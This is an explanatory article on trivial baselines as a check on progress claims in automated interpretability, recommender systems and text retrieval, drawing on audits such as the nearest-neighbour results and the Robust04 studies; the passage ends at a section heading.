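# Trivial baselines as a check on claimed progress in automated interpretability

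## What a trivial baseline is and how automated interpretability is scored

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain what goes on inside language models. One model receives another's internal activations, or the texts that trigger them, and writes an explanation in ordinary English. Researchers turned to this approach because the networks have far too many parts for people to label by hand. They score these explanations numerically, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a much simpler method would get on the same test. A trivial baseline is such a method, one that involves little or no learning.

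For example, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a common test of fact extraction. One was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original model's internal state and given that state as input. The other was the ordinary model, given only the text. Both averaged 0.64 correct. A model can therefore do well on this test without access to the internal state, so a good score is not evidence that a method used it. The tie does not show that the internal state holds nothing beyond the text, or that the method would do no better than the ordinary model on a harder test.

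### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. An activation holds a great deal of information about what the model is doing, but a person can't tell what that information is by reading the numbers. The model under study is called the target model.

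The first units that researchers tried to interpret were neurons, single hidden units that each output one number per token. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and attention moved to features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit read from it, that is meant to stand for one concept. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

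x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original vector while keeping the number of active features small. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) examines autoencoders in which fewer than 60 features are active at a time, out of up to 131,000 for a single layer.

Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The dispute matters little for scoring, because the procedure below works for anything that yields one number per token.

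### From texts to a label to a score

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is typical. They run the target model over 10 million tokens of text and record where and how strongly each feature is active. They then show an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of the pattern, called the label. A scorer model receives the label and a fresh set of snippets, and predicts where the feature is active. The feature's auto-interpretability score measures how well the scorer does this.

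Earlier pipelines mostly showed the explainer the texts where the feature was most active. The resulting labels were clear but could miss much of what a feature does. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When Paulo and colleagues sampled across the whole range of activation strengths, the label also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its scores rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on one test and from 0.74 to 0.93 on another. The feature seems to detect a string of letters, which a lookup table could also do.

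Three scores are in common use, and a small example shows how they differ. EleutherAI, the research group that released the pipeline as open-source code, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The feature is active in the first two of these four invented sentences: "Don't stop now", "They won't stop", "The bus stop closed" and "The kettle boiled".

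In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The simulator score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In detection, the scorer sees whole snippets and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippets are marked, and the scorer answers yes or no to whether they are the ones the label describes. A common summary for both tests is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the scorer accepts the items it should accept and how often it rejects those it should reject. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

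We can compare two faulty labels, one too broad and one too narrow. We assume that the scorer applies each label literally, every word counts as one token, and the true activation is 1 where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere. For fuzzing, "stop" is marked in the first two sentences for the two correct items, and "now" and "kettle" are marked for the two incorrect ones.

| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
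|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" (too broad) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (too narrow) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Simulation favors the broad label over the narrow one, a bias that EleutherAI points out. Fuzzing does not reveal the broad label's fault at all, because none of the wrong marks falls on a "stop". Scores for real features can also differ between methods. Paulo and colleagues report a feature, active on the word "is" in certain sentences, whose label scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

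The bus stop does a lot of work in this example. Take it out, put in any sentence without the word "stop", and the broad label scores a perfect 1.00 on all three tests. Yet most pipelines draw their non-activating snippets at random from a huge corpus, where the trigger word will seldom turn up. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such snippets cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context. The same caution applies to a strong recent figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a judge model descriptions of neurons, and it predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage; the comparison was with random text. (They ran stricter tests too, including token-by-token simulation.)

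Scores also depend on details unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the labels. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. A baseline score borrowed from another paper is therefore of very little use, and the baseline has to be scored on the same items as the method.

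### Labels, verbalizers and self-reports

Feature labeling is one of three kinds of method whose scores need this check. Most labels come from prompting a general-purpose model, as above. Others come from a trained explainer, a language model fine-tuned to explain a target model's features or computations.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives the target model's activations directly, rather than a list of features, and describes them in words or answers questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which pairs a verbalizer with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers hope verbalizers have privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that someone who sees only its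 inputs and outputs lacks. But a verbalizer may instead be doing text inversion, which means it merely recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that.

The target model can also report on its own state or give reasons for its own answer. Here too, researchers often claim that the model has privileged access. They commonly grade stated reasons by simulatability, which is how well an observer predicts the model's outputs, usually compared with and without those reasons.

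### What each baseline removes

Every baseline removes something that is supposed to explain the method's success. If the score stays about as high without it, it was not needed for that test.

Some baselines involve no learning. A lookup table stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears, regardless of context. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which introduced simulation scoring, already included baselines of this sort. The natural counterpart for a trained explainer is a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the labelled feature most similar to the new one and copies its label.

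A text-only baseline is a language model that gets the same question and the input text, but no activations or other information from inside the target model. It is the right comparison wherever text inversion is possible.

A null model removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, trained new SAEs on the result and reran the whole labelling pipeline. This takes a lot of compute, but nothing in the scrambled layers comes from learning. Brain imaging has a well-known precedent, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses with the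 standard analysis of the day. Null-model results need careful interpretation because, as Heap and colleagues note, a random network still computes something and may pass along structure already in the text. Labels for its features can therefore be both accurate and trivial.

The last group of baselines removes the explanation itself. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Neuronpedia's pipeline had cut each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the feature's peak, so the ninth token was almost always marked. In the non-activating snippets it almost never was. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked uses neither the label nor the text, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.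 The site had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the non-activating snippets are placed at random instead, the rule's balanced accuracy drops to 0.880, and it beats the language models on barely half of the runs.

Such rules can fail on better test items. Chen also cut snippets from natural text at random offsets and ran simulation on them. The best position-only rule scored 0.015, while Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, scored 0.331 with the real labels.

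### Floor and baseline share

Comparing cases with different scales requires a zero point, or floor, which is the score of an uninformative answer, such as a guess or an explanation written for a different, randomly chosen item. For balanced accuracy the floor should be 0.5. Paulo and colleagues measured close to that when they gave their scorer random labels. The median was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the real labels.

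A trivial baseline can score much higher when the metric is plain accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores each label by accuracy on 14 sequences, 10 of them drawn at random. A judge that always answered "none of these" would be right on 10 of the 14, an accuracy of 0.71, provided the random sequences really are inactive. A score of 0.80 would then be only 0.09 above the baseline.

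With a floor in hand, a single ratio expresses how much of a result the baseline matches. Call it the baseline share (it is not a standard statistic in the field):

baseline share = (baseline score − floor) / (method score − floor)

Suppose a method scores 0.80, a baseline scores 0.65, and the floor is 0.50. The method is 0.30 above the floor and the baseline is 0.15 above it, so the share is 0.5. Dividing the raw scores would have given 0.81 and made the baseline look much stronger than it is. The share also depends heavily on the choice of floor, and would fall to 0.25 if the true floor were 0.60. When the method barely clears the floor, small differences in score change the ratio so much that it is best not used.

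Shares can exceed 1. For example, Chen's ninth-token rule has a share of about 1.4 on the stored fuzzing runs, using a floor of 0.5. On the natural snippets, the best position rule has a share of about 0.01, using a floor of 0.013, which is Jev's score with shuffled labels.

If the share is near 1, the test cannot separate the method from the baseline. The method may still work differently from the baseline, and Chen's data contain a little evidence that it does. For 50 of the features, Chen picked out the items that the ninth-token rule gets wrong, 16 for each of three language-model scorers. Each scorer accepted at least 9 of the 11 activating snippets that the rule would have rejected, and rejected all 5 non-activating snippets that the rule would have accepted. Sixteen items is not many, and the scorers may have used other cues, such as the number of marks. But on this evidence they were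 not simply checking the ninth token, even though a rule that did so outscored them.

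## Recommender systems: neural models against nearest neighbours

Before the ninth-token rule, simple methods had already outscored elaborate models in research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, songs or products to show each user of an online service. From about 2015, researchers in that field turned to deep neural networks, and many papers reported better accuracy than earlier methods. In 2019 a small group reran some of these experiments and added a few old, simple methods that the papers had left out or barely tuned. These usually did as well as the neural networks or better. Several later audits have examined whether researchers changed their habits once the problem was known.

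### The task and the simple methods

In top-n recommendation, the data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a 1 if the user bought, watched or rated the item. Researchers hide some of the 1s, and a method then ranks items for each user, aiming to place the hidden ones in the first n. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that land there, and it is called hit rate when each user has only one hidden item. NDCG gives more credit for higher places, and a single hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1).

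The simplest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. It knows nothing about the individual user.

Item nearest neighbours compares columns. If rᵢ is the column for item i, the similarity of items i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

An item's score for a user is the sum of its similarities to the items the user already has, counting only the k closest neighbours. The shrink term h lowers similarities most when they are based on few buyers. Suppose four people bought item A, nine bought item B, and three of them bought both. With h = 0 the similarity is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5. Items C and D have one buyer each, the same person, so their similarity is 1. With h = 6 the two values become 0.25 and 0.14, and the better-supported pair scores higher. User nearest neighbours applies the same method to rows, and recommends what similar users have.

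The graph method P³α uses a three-step random walk from a user to one of their items, then to another user who has that item, then to one of that user's items. It ranks items by how likely the walk is to end on them, after raising each step's probability to the power α. A variant, RP³β, also divides each item's score by its popularity raised to the power β, which reduces the advantage of popular items.

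Two other families are simple but not trivial, because they learn their weights from the data. Linear models such as SLIM and EASE score an item as a weighted sum of the user's other items, with weights fitted by regression. Matrix factorization gives each user a vector p and each item a vector q, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product, p · q = Σ p_f q_f.

### The 2019 audit

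Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, reviewed the long papers at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 that proposed a deep-learning method for top-n recommendation. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and they could obtain at least one of its datasets, along with the split into training and test data or enough detail to recreate that split. They asked the authors for any missing material and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers met these criteria.

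For these seven, they kept the original datasets and, with a few corrections, the original evaluation procedure. They ran the neural methods with the settings the papers reported as best, and tuned every baseline by Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Each search tried 35 settings, with k between 5 and 800 and h between 0 and 1,000.

In six of the seven cases, the neural method did not consistently beat the simple ones. The best-known of the six is neural collaborative filtering, published in 2017, which replaces the dot product in matrix factorization with a neural network. Its strongest version is NeuMF. The test hides one item per user, and the method ranks that item among 100 random others. These are the audit's results on data from Pinterest, the image-sharing site, and MovieLens, a film-rating site. HR@5, the hit rate, is the share of hidden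 items ranked in the top five.

| Test | Most popular | User neighbours | Item neighbours | P³α | RP³β | SLIM | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest HR@5 | 0.1663 | 0.7001 | 0.7100 | 0.7008 | 0.7105 | – | 0.7024 |
| Pinterest NDCG@5 | 0.1065 | 0.5033 | 0.5092 | 0.5018 | 0.5116 | – | 0.4983 |
| Pinterest HR@10 | 0.2744 | 0.8610 | 0.8744 | 0.8667 | 0.8740 | – | 0.8719 |
| Pinterest NDCG@10 | 0.1412 | 0.5557 | 0.5629 | 0.5559 | 0.5650 | – | 0.5536 |
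| MovieLens HR@5 | 0.3043 | 0.4916 | 0.4829 | 0.4811 | 0.4922 | 0.5589 | 0.5486 |
| MovieLens NDCG@5 | 0.2062 | 0.3328 | 0.3328 | 0.3331 | 0.3409 | 0.3961 | 0.3840 |
| MovieLens HR@10 | 0.4531 | 0.6705 | 0.6596 | 0.6464 | 0.6715 | 0.7161 | 0.7120 |
| MovieLens NDCG@10 | 0.2542 | 0.3908 | 0.3900 | 0.3867 | 0.3991 | 0.4470 | 0.4369 |

A random ranking of 101 items puts the hidden one in the top ten about 10% of the time. With that as the floor, item nearest neighbours has a baseline share of 1.00 for HR@10 on Pinterest. The margins there are tiny, so the neural model, NeuMF, looks no better than nearest neighbours, though the results don't show that it is worse. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beats the neighbour and graph methods, although RP³β still has a share of 0.93 and even a list of the most popular items has 0.58. SLIM, a linear model, does beat NeuMF on that dataset.

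Some neural models lost by much wider margins. On data from Epinions, a consumer review site, a method called CMN put the hidden item in the top ten for 50% of users, while the list of most popular items did so for 66%. With a list of 50, CDL, a recommender of scientific articles, found 5% of the hidden items, while nearest neighbours found 21% by comparing the articles' content. CDL did beat the baselines on some of its datasets, but only with lists of more than 100 items, which are unusually long.

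The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the neighbour and graph methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over SLIM vanished on film ratings from Netflix when the auditors used NDCG both to tune the models and to score them, and they saw something similar on MovieLens.

### Eleven of twelve

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) extended the audit to six conferences and 26 papers, of which 12 had a reproducible setup. They tried 50 settings for each baseline and added linear models and matrix factorization to every comparison. Simple methods outperformed 11 of the 12 neural ones.

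That headline figure combines two kinds of baseline. Nearest neighbours and similarly basic methods were enough in 8 of the 11 cases, but the other 3 required models that learn from data, so 8 of 12 is the fairer count for trivial baselines. Some of the beaten models still outperformed the baselines on particular datasets. CDL and its successor CVAE won on a very sparse dataset with a single training example per user. DMF had a hit rate of 0.78 on Amazon film ratings, compared with 0.74 for the best baseline. It is not known how the 14 papers without a reproducible setup would have fared.

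Mult-VAE was again the exception and clearly beat the methods of its day on one of two datasets. EASE, a linear model that appeared a year later, beat Mult-VAE on 9 of 12 measurements. The simple methods also train much faster. On the same machine and the MovieLens data, NeuMF took four hours to train, SLIM took four minutes and EASE took about 12 seconds.

The auditors tuned the baselines afresh but left the neural methods with their published settings, and NeuMF's creators objected along these lines. They sent the auditors a new configuration, with settings from different ranges and small changes to the training procedure, which improved NeuMF's results slightly but did not change the conclusions. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues accept that better configurations may exist for all twelve methods, but they were testing claims that researchers had made using the published settings. The creators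 of another method, NeuRec, tried to help the auditors reproduce its published results, but together they could not find out why the rerun fell short.

### How hard it is to run a baseline well

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, tested older methods on MovieLens 10M, a public benchmark. Its results should have been reliable, because researchers had agreed on how to split the data and to score methods by the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings (lower is better). Over five years, papers at major conferences had reduced the reported error to 0.7634. Bayesian matrix factorization, a method from the previous decade, had been reported in the same literature at 0.8197, but reached 0.7633 when Rendle and his coauthors set it up carefully. Ordinary matrix factorization, reported under two different names at 0.8256 and 0.803, reached 0.7720. Adding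 the time of each rating and the set of films each user had watched, both ideas about ten years old, reduced the error to 0.7523. Adding the set of other users who had watched each film reduced it to 0.7485.

This is unusually clean evidence because the data, the split and the metric stayed the same, so the whole improvement in a given old method came from how someone ran it. Significance tests would not have caught the problem. One paper had reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its run of Bayesian matrix factorization, while careful setup improved the result by about 0.056. The standard deviation measures variation within one setup, so it cannot show that the setup is bad. Rerunning the original code does not help either, because it repeats the bad setup. Rendle and colleagues point out that the newer methods might also improve with more care, so their result does not settle which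 method is best.

They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran until 2009 to cut the error of the company's own recommender by 10%. Many teams worked on plain matrix factorization, and tuning reduced the published error for essentially the same model from 0.9094 to 0.8985. The best entry of any kind improved by a similar amount, about 0.010, in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes.

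A second study, *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020), tested the dot product itself. Supporters of neural collaborative filtering had argued that a neural network of the right type can approximate any continuous function, so it should do at least as well as a fixed formula such as the dot product. The study tuned plain matrix factorization, which uses the dot product, on the original data splits. Matrix factorization had a top-ten hit rate of 0.7294 on MovieLens and 0.8895 on Pinterest, against 0.7093 and 0.8777 for NeuMF in the extended audit. It also beat the 2017 paper's figures in almost every comparison, even though those figures came from the training round that did best on the test data.

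The network can represent a dot product, but in experiments on artificial data it needed a lot of capacity and many examples to learn one accurately, unless the vectors were short. The 2017 paper included a version of matrix factorization that did poorly, and Rendle and colleagues found a likely reason. That version generalized the dot product by multiplying each term by an extra learned weight, giving Σ w_f p_f q_f. Training penalized large values of p and q to prevent overfitting, but not large values of w. The model could therefore shrink p and q, enlarge w to compensate, and make the same predictions with less penalty, which weakened the baseline's protection against overfitting.

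### Later audits

Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between users and items, came next. Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues (2023) reimplemented six of them in *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering* and replicated the published results. The original papers had mostly compared their models with one another and with only one or two methods from outside the family. When Anelli and colleagues added the missing baselines, RP³β came second on the Yelp dataset, ahead of five of the six graph models. On some other datasets the better graph models did beat the tuned simple methods, so these findings are milder than those of 2019 and 2021.

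In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) found 13 recent papers in top conferences and journals on models that try to infer a user's intent. They got the code for five to run, and at least one traditional method beat each of the five models. On Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, the 2023 model DCCF had a recall of 0.189 in the top 20 recommendations, while the traditional method RP³β had 0.245. Another model, KGIN, took about 33 hours to train on a dataset where item nearest neighbours took under three minutes and gave better recommendations.

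In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested four recommenders built on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. All four had appeared at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, in 2023 and 2024. An existing baseline did as well as or better than each of them, and in several cases nearest neighbours did. The results of some diffusion models also varied by up to 18% between runs, more than many of the gains that papers in this field report.

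Evidence on language-model recommenders is thinner. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) retests a method that recommends from user profiles written in ordinary language. It compares the method with the most-popular list, both kinds of nearest neighbours, matrix factorization and NeuMF, a better selection than many earlier papers offered. It leaves out two of the original baselines because the official repository has no code for them. On TripAdvisor data the method reached an NDCG@10 of 0.961, which the paper calls highly competitive. However, scores so close to the maximum of 1 leave little room for any method to stand out on that test.

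Researchers share more code than they used to. Benigni and colleagues cite a recent finding that 90% of a sample of graph-based papers came with code for the proposed model. But sharing code is not enough to make an experiment repeatable, and Shehzad and colleagues could run 38% of papers, almost the same proportion as the 39% in 2019. RecSys, the field's main conference, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020, and it grew from 2 papers that year to 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the track and found better documentation but little change in method. Of the 50 papers they analyzed, 29 did not report how they had split the data. Researchers are still releasing common test frameworks, such as *Eval4DiRec* (2026) for diffusion models.

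The audits show little improvement in how papers published up to 2024 chose and tuned their baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach took part in four of these audits, so the audits are less independent than their number suggests. But Rendle's group and Anelli's group worked separately, and both found that papers had neglected strong simple methods.

### Why the baselines were weak

The auditors found unequal tuning more often than any other fault. The CMN paper included item nearest neighbours but left out the shrink term, and the neural collaborative filtering paper varied only the number of neighbours. Some researchers create the inequality by fixing the vector length in the name of fairness. The KGIN paper set it to 64 for every model, and the DCCF paper set it to 32 for its baselines. Shehzad and colleagues object that the best length differs between models and datasets, so a fixed value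 can badly weaken a competitor. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias leads researchers to work hard on their own method and stop early on the others.

Later papers can also inherit a weak comparison from earlier ones. Most of the later neural methods in the extended audit used neural collaborative filtering as a baseline, so beating it came to count as progress whether or not it was strong. CVAE did outperform CDL, but simple methods beat both on most of their datasets. Anelli and colleagues found graph papers that copied baseline results from earlier papers without rerunning the experiments, and most of the scores for shared baselines in one 2024 intent paper exactly match those in its 2023 predecessor. Meanwhile, P³α and RP³β remained almost unknown, though both had appeared at respected venues.

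Free choice of tests can also produce an apparent gain, even when everyone tunes honestly. The survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (2017) had already called the selection of datasets and baselines seemingly arbitrary. The 12 methods in the extended audit were tested on 18 datasets between them, with list lengths from 1 to 300. A researcher who computes ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one false gain.

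Some papers also contained plain errors. The number of training passes over the data should be fixed before the final test, but for 7 of the 12 methods, the code or the reported results relied on whichever pass did best on the test data. On the data split shared for SpectralCF, its recall was 50% above the best baseline. When the auditors made a random split, as the paper described, its recall in the top 20 fell to 0.184, just below the 0.185 of the most-popular list. One of KGIN's datasets had training examples in the test set for 17,290 of its 23,566 users.

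Errors can hurt the baselines too, and they still occur. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined HuggingBench, a recent recommender benchmark. The benchmark's configuration listed several learning rates to try for each model, but the tuning software ignored the list and trained every version at the default rate. Anyone reading the configuration would have thought the learning rates had been tuned. The benchmark also reported a recall of 0.0004 for KGIN, about what a random ranking gets. The auditors got the same score when they ran the benchmark's adapted code, and used KGIN's original implementation for their other experiments.

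Incentives help to explain why these faults last. Netflix contestants were rewarded for lowering the error however old their method was, so people kept improving matrix factorization. Most reviewers would see nothing new in a paper that did the same. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues add that reviewers may rate work lower if it uses no deep learning, and that tuning a large neural baseline can take days or weeks, so researchers are tempted to reuse settings from an earlier paper. These problems are not limited to neural networks or recommendation. Ten years before the first audit, researchers in text retrieval had reported improvements that did not accumulate.

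## Text retrieval: improvements measured against weak baselines

In 2009, four researchers at the University of Melbourne conducted the first audit of text retrieval, collecting a decade of published search results. Many of the papers claimed significant gains, but the scores showed no upward trend. A second audit, in 2019, found weak baselines in much of the work on neural networks too. Within months, a new kind of neural network beat the strong baselines, and one of the field's harshest critics withdrew the criticism.

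### The task, the score and BM25

In ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. Researchers usually test such systems on collections from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation. A TREC collection consists of documents, topics that state what a user wants to know, and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Each topic has a short title, a longer description and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. Judging half a million documents for every topic is impractical, so assessors read only a pool of the top results from the participating systems. Documents outside the pool are scored as irrelevant.

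The main score is average precision (AP). For a topic with R relevant documents,

AP = (1/R) Σ P(i) · rel(i)

Here P(i) is the share of relevant documents among the first i results, and rel(i) is 1 if result i is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, its AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. Papers report the mean over all topics. A random ranking of a large collection scores close to 0.

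The standard simple method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts words and ignores their order. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives it in this form:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, D) + k₁K)

K = 1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl

IDF(t) = log[(N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

The sum runs over the terms t in the query Q, and f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in document D. The inverse document frequency, IDF, gives more weight to rare words. It is calculated from N, the number of documents, and n(t), the number that contain t. |D| is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length. b controls the penalty for long documents, and k₁ controls how soon the gain in score from repeating a word levels off.

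The research toolkit Anserini defaults to k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With these settings, a word in a document of average length contributes its IDF multiplied by 1.00 if it occurs once, 1.31 if it occurs twice and 1.74 if it occurs ten times. In a document twice as long as average, a word that occurs once contributes 0.84 times its IDF.

Researchers often add query expansion to BM25. The common version, RM3, runs the query, takes characteristic words from the top few documents, adds them to the query and searches again. It needs relevance judgments only to tune a handful of settings.

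### A decade without a trend

In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) analyzed results from two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Their workshop report on the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, counts 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about retrieval quality. For each collection, they compared the published scores with those of the systems in the original TREC evaluation.

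Only three of the surveyed papers reported any ad hoc score above the best automatic TREC run. Even in 2008, many new results on old collections fell below the median run from ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection using BM25 and query expansion, higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005. Readers could easily miss this because the papers used 83 variants of just 11 base collections, and their scores were seldom comparable. The survey did find steady gains on one task, a 2003 web search task, so its method could detect progress.

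The best TREC run is a demanding standard, and Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, argue that it was partly the wrong one. The top runs commonly used the whole topic, while many papers searched with the topic's title alone. On every collection that Kharazmi and colleagues replotted, more than one published result beat the best title-only run, and on two collections most did. Claims that search had not improved at all were therefore too strong, but the finding that many papers used weak baselines stands.

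### Additivity

A gain is additive if it survives when researchers apply the same technique to a strong baseline. In an invented example of a gain that can fail this test, the query is "heart attack" and three documents are relevant. Document A uses both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", while B and C use mostly the medical term. The weak baseline matches only the query words and ranks the three documents 1st, 6th and 10th. A new technique adds synonyms from a medical dictionary, which moves them to 1st, 2nd and 4th. The strong baseline uses query expansion, which already finds the medical term in document A, so adding the dictionary may not improve its ranking.

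| System | Ranks of A, B, C | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | 1, 6, 10 | 0.54 |
| Weak baseline + dictionary | 1, 2, 4 | 0.92 |
| Strong baseline | 1, 2, 4 | 0.92 |
| Strong baseline + dictionary | 1, 2, 4 | 0.92 |

The dictionary adds 0.37 to the weak baseline and nothing to the strong one, because the strong baseline already supplies the missing words that the dictionary would add. Ten papers could each supply those words in a different way and report a significant gain over 0.54 without raising the best score above 0.92. A significance test would not reveal this problem, just as it would not have revealed that the recommender baselines were badly tuned.

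Additivity differs from baseline share, which compares two methods used separately. Even if a baseline matches most of a method's score, the two combined could still score higher than the baseline alone.

When real techniques are combined, their gains add up only partly. Armstrong and colleagues switched standard techniques on and off in one search engine and found that the gains were "additive on average", though the benefit of each depended on which others were running. Kharazmi and colleagues tested six methods that rerank results to cover several meanings of a query, applying them to 71 systems from TREC's web search evaluations. A significant gain over a weak system did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse. A 2017 study of the same kind of reranking found additive gains after tuning the methods more carefully, so poor tuning may also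 explain some of these failures.

### Neural rankers on Robust04

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, argued that the problem had returned with neural networks. Lin tuned BM25 with RM3 on Robust04, a TREC collection of about 500,000 news documents and 250 topics, and compared it with two recent, unnamed neural papers. The tuned baseline reached an AP of 0.2973, against 0.2971 for the first paper's best model. The second paper reported 0.272 for its best model and 0.250 for its strongest baseline, while Lin's baseline reached 0.299. With a floor of 0, the baseline shares are 1.00 and 1.10. Lin's baseline needed RM3's query expansion to beat the second paper's model, since tuned BM25 alone reached only 0.253. The second paper also used Robust04 only as a side experiment and ran its main tests on another collection.

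Lin acknowledged that two papers are only examples. For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, looked for every paper with results on Robust04 and extracted scores from 109 of them. In 36 papers, the baseline scored below the median TREC run of 2004, and in 25, even the best result scored below it. Sixty-five papers, including 12 of the 18 neural ones, reported nothing better than RM3 with its default settings. The highest AP, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

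Yang and colleagues then tested additivity directly. They used each of five neural rankers from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, to rerank the results of tuned BM25 with RM3. Each document's final score was a weighted average of its neural and baseline scores, with the weight chosen on held-out topics.

| System | AP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 0.3033 | – |
| + DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
| + CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
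| + KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| + DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| + DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM's gain was statistically significant. The original DRMM paper had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over plain BM25, and about half of that gain remained over the strong baseline.

The result applies to MatchZoo's versions of the models, trained on the judgments for a few hundred topics. Search companies have far more data from users' clicks, and neither Lin nor Yang and colleagues disputed that neural rankers could do well with it. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin co-wrote, a later study found the same pattern with more models and completely different code.

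### The baseline falls

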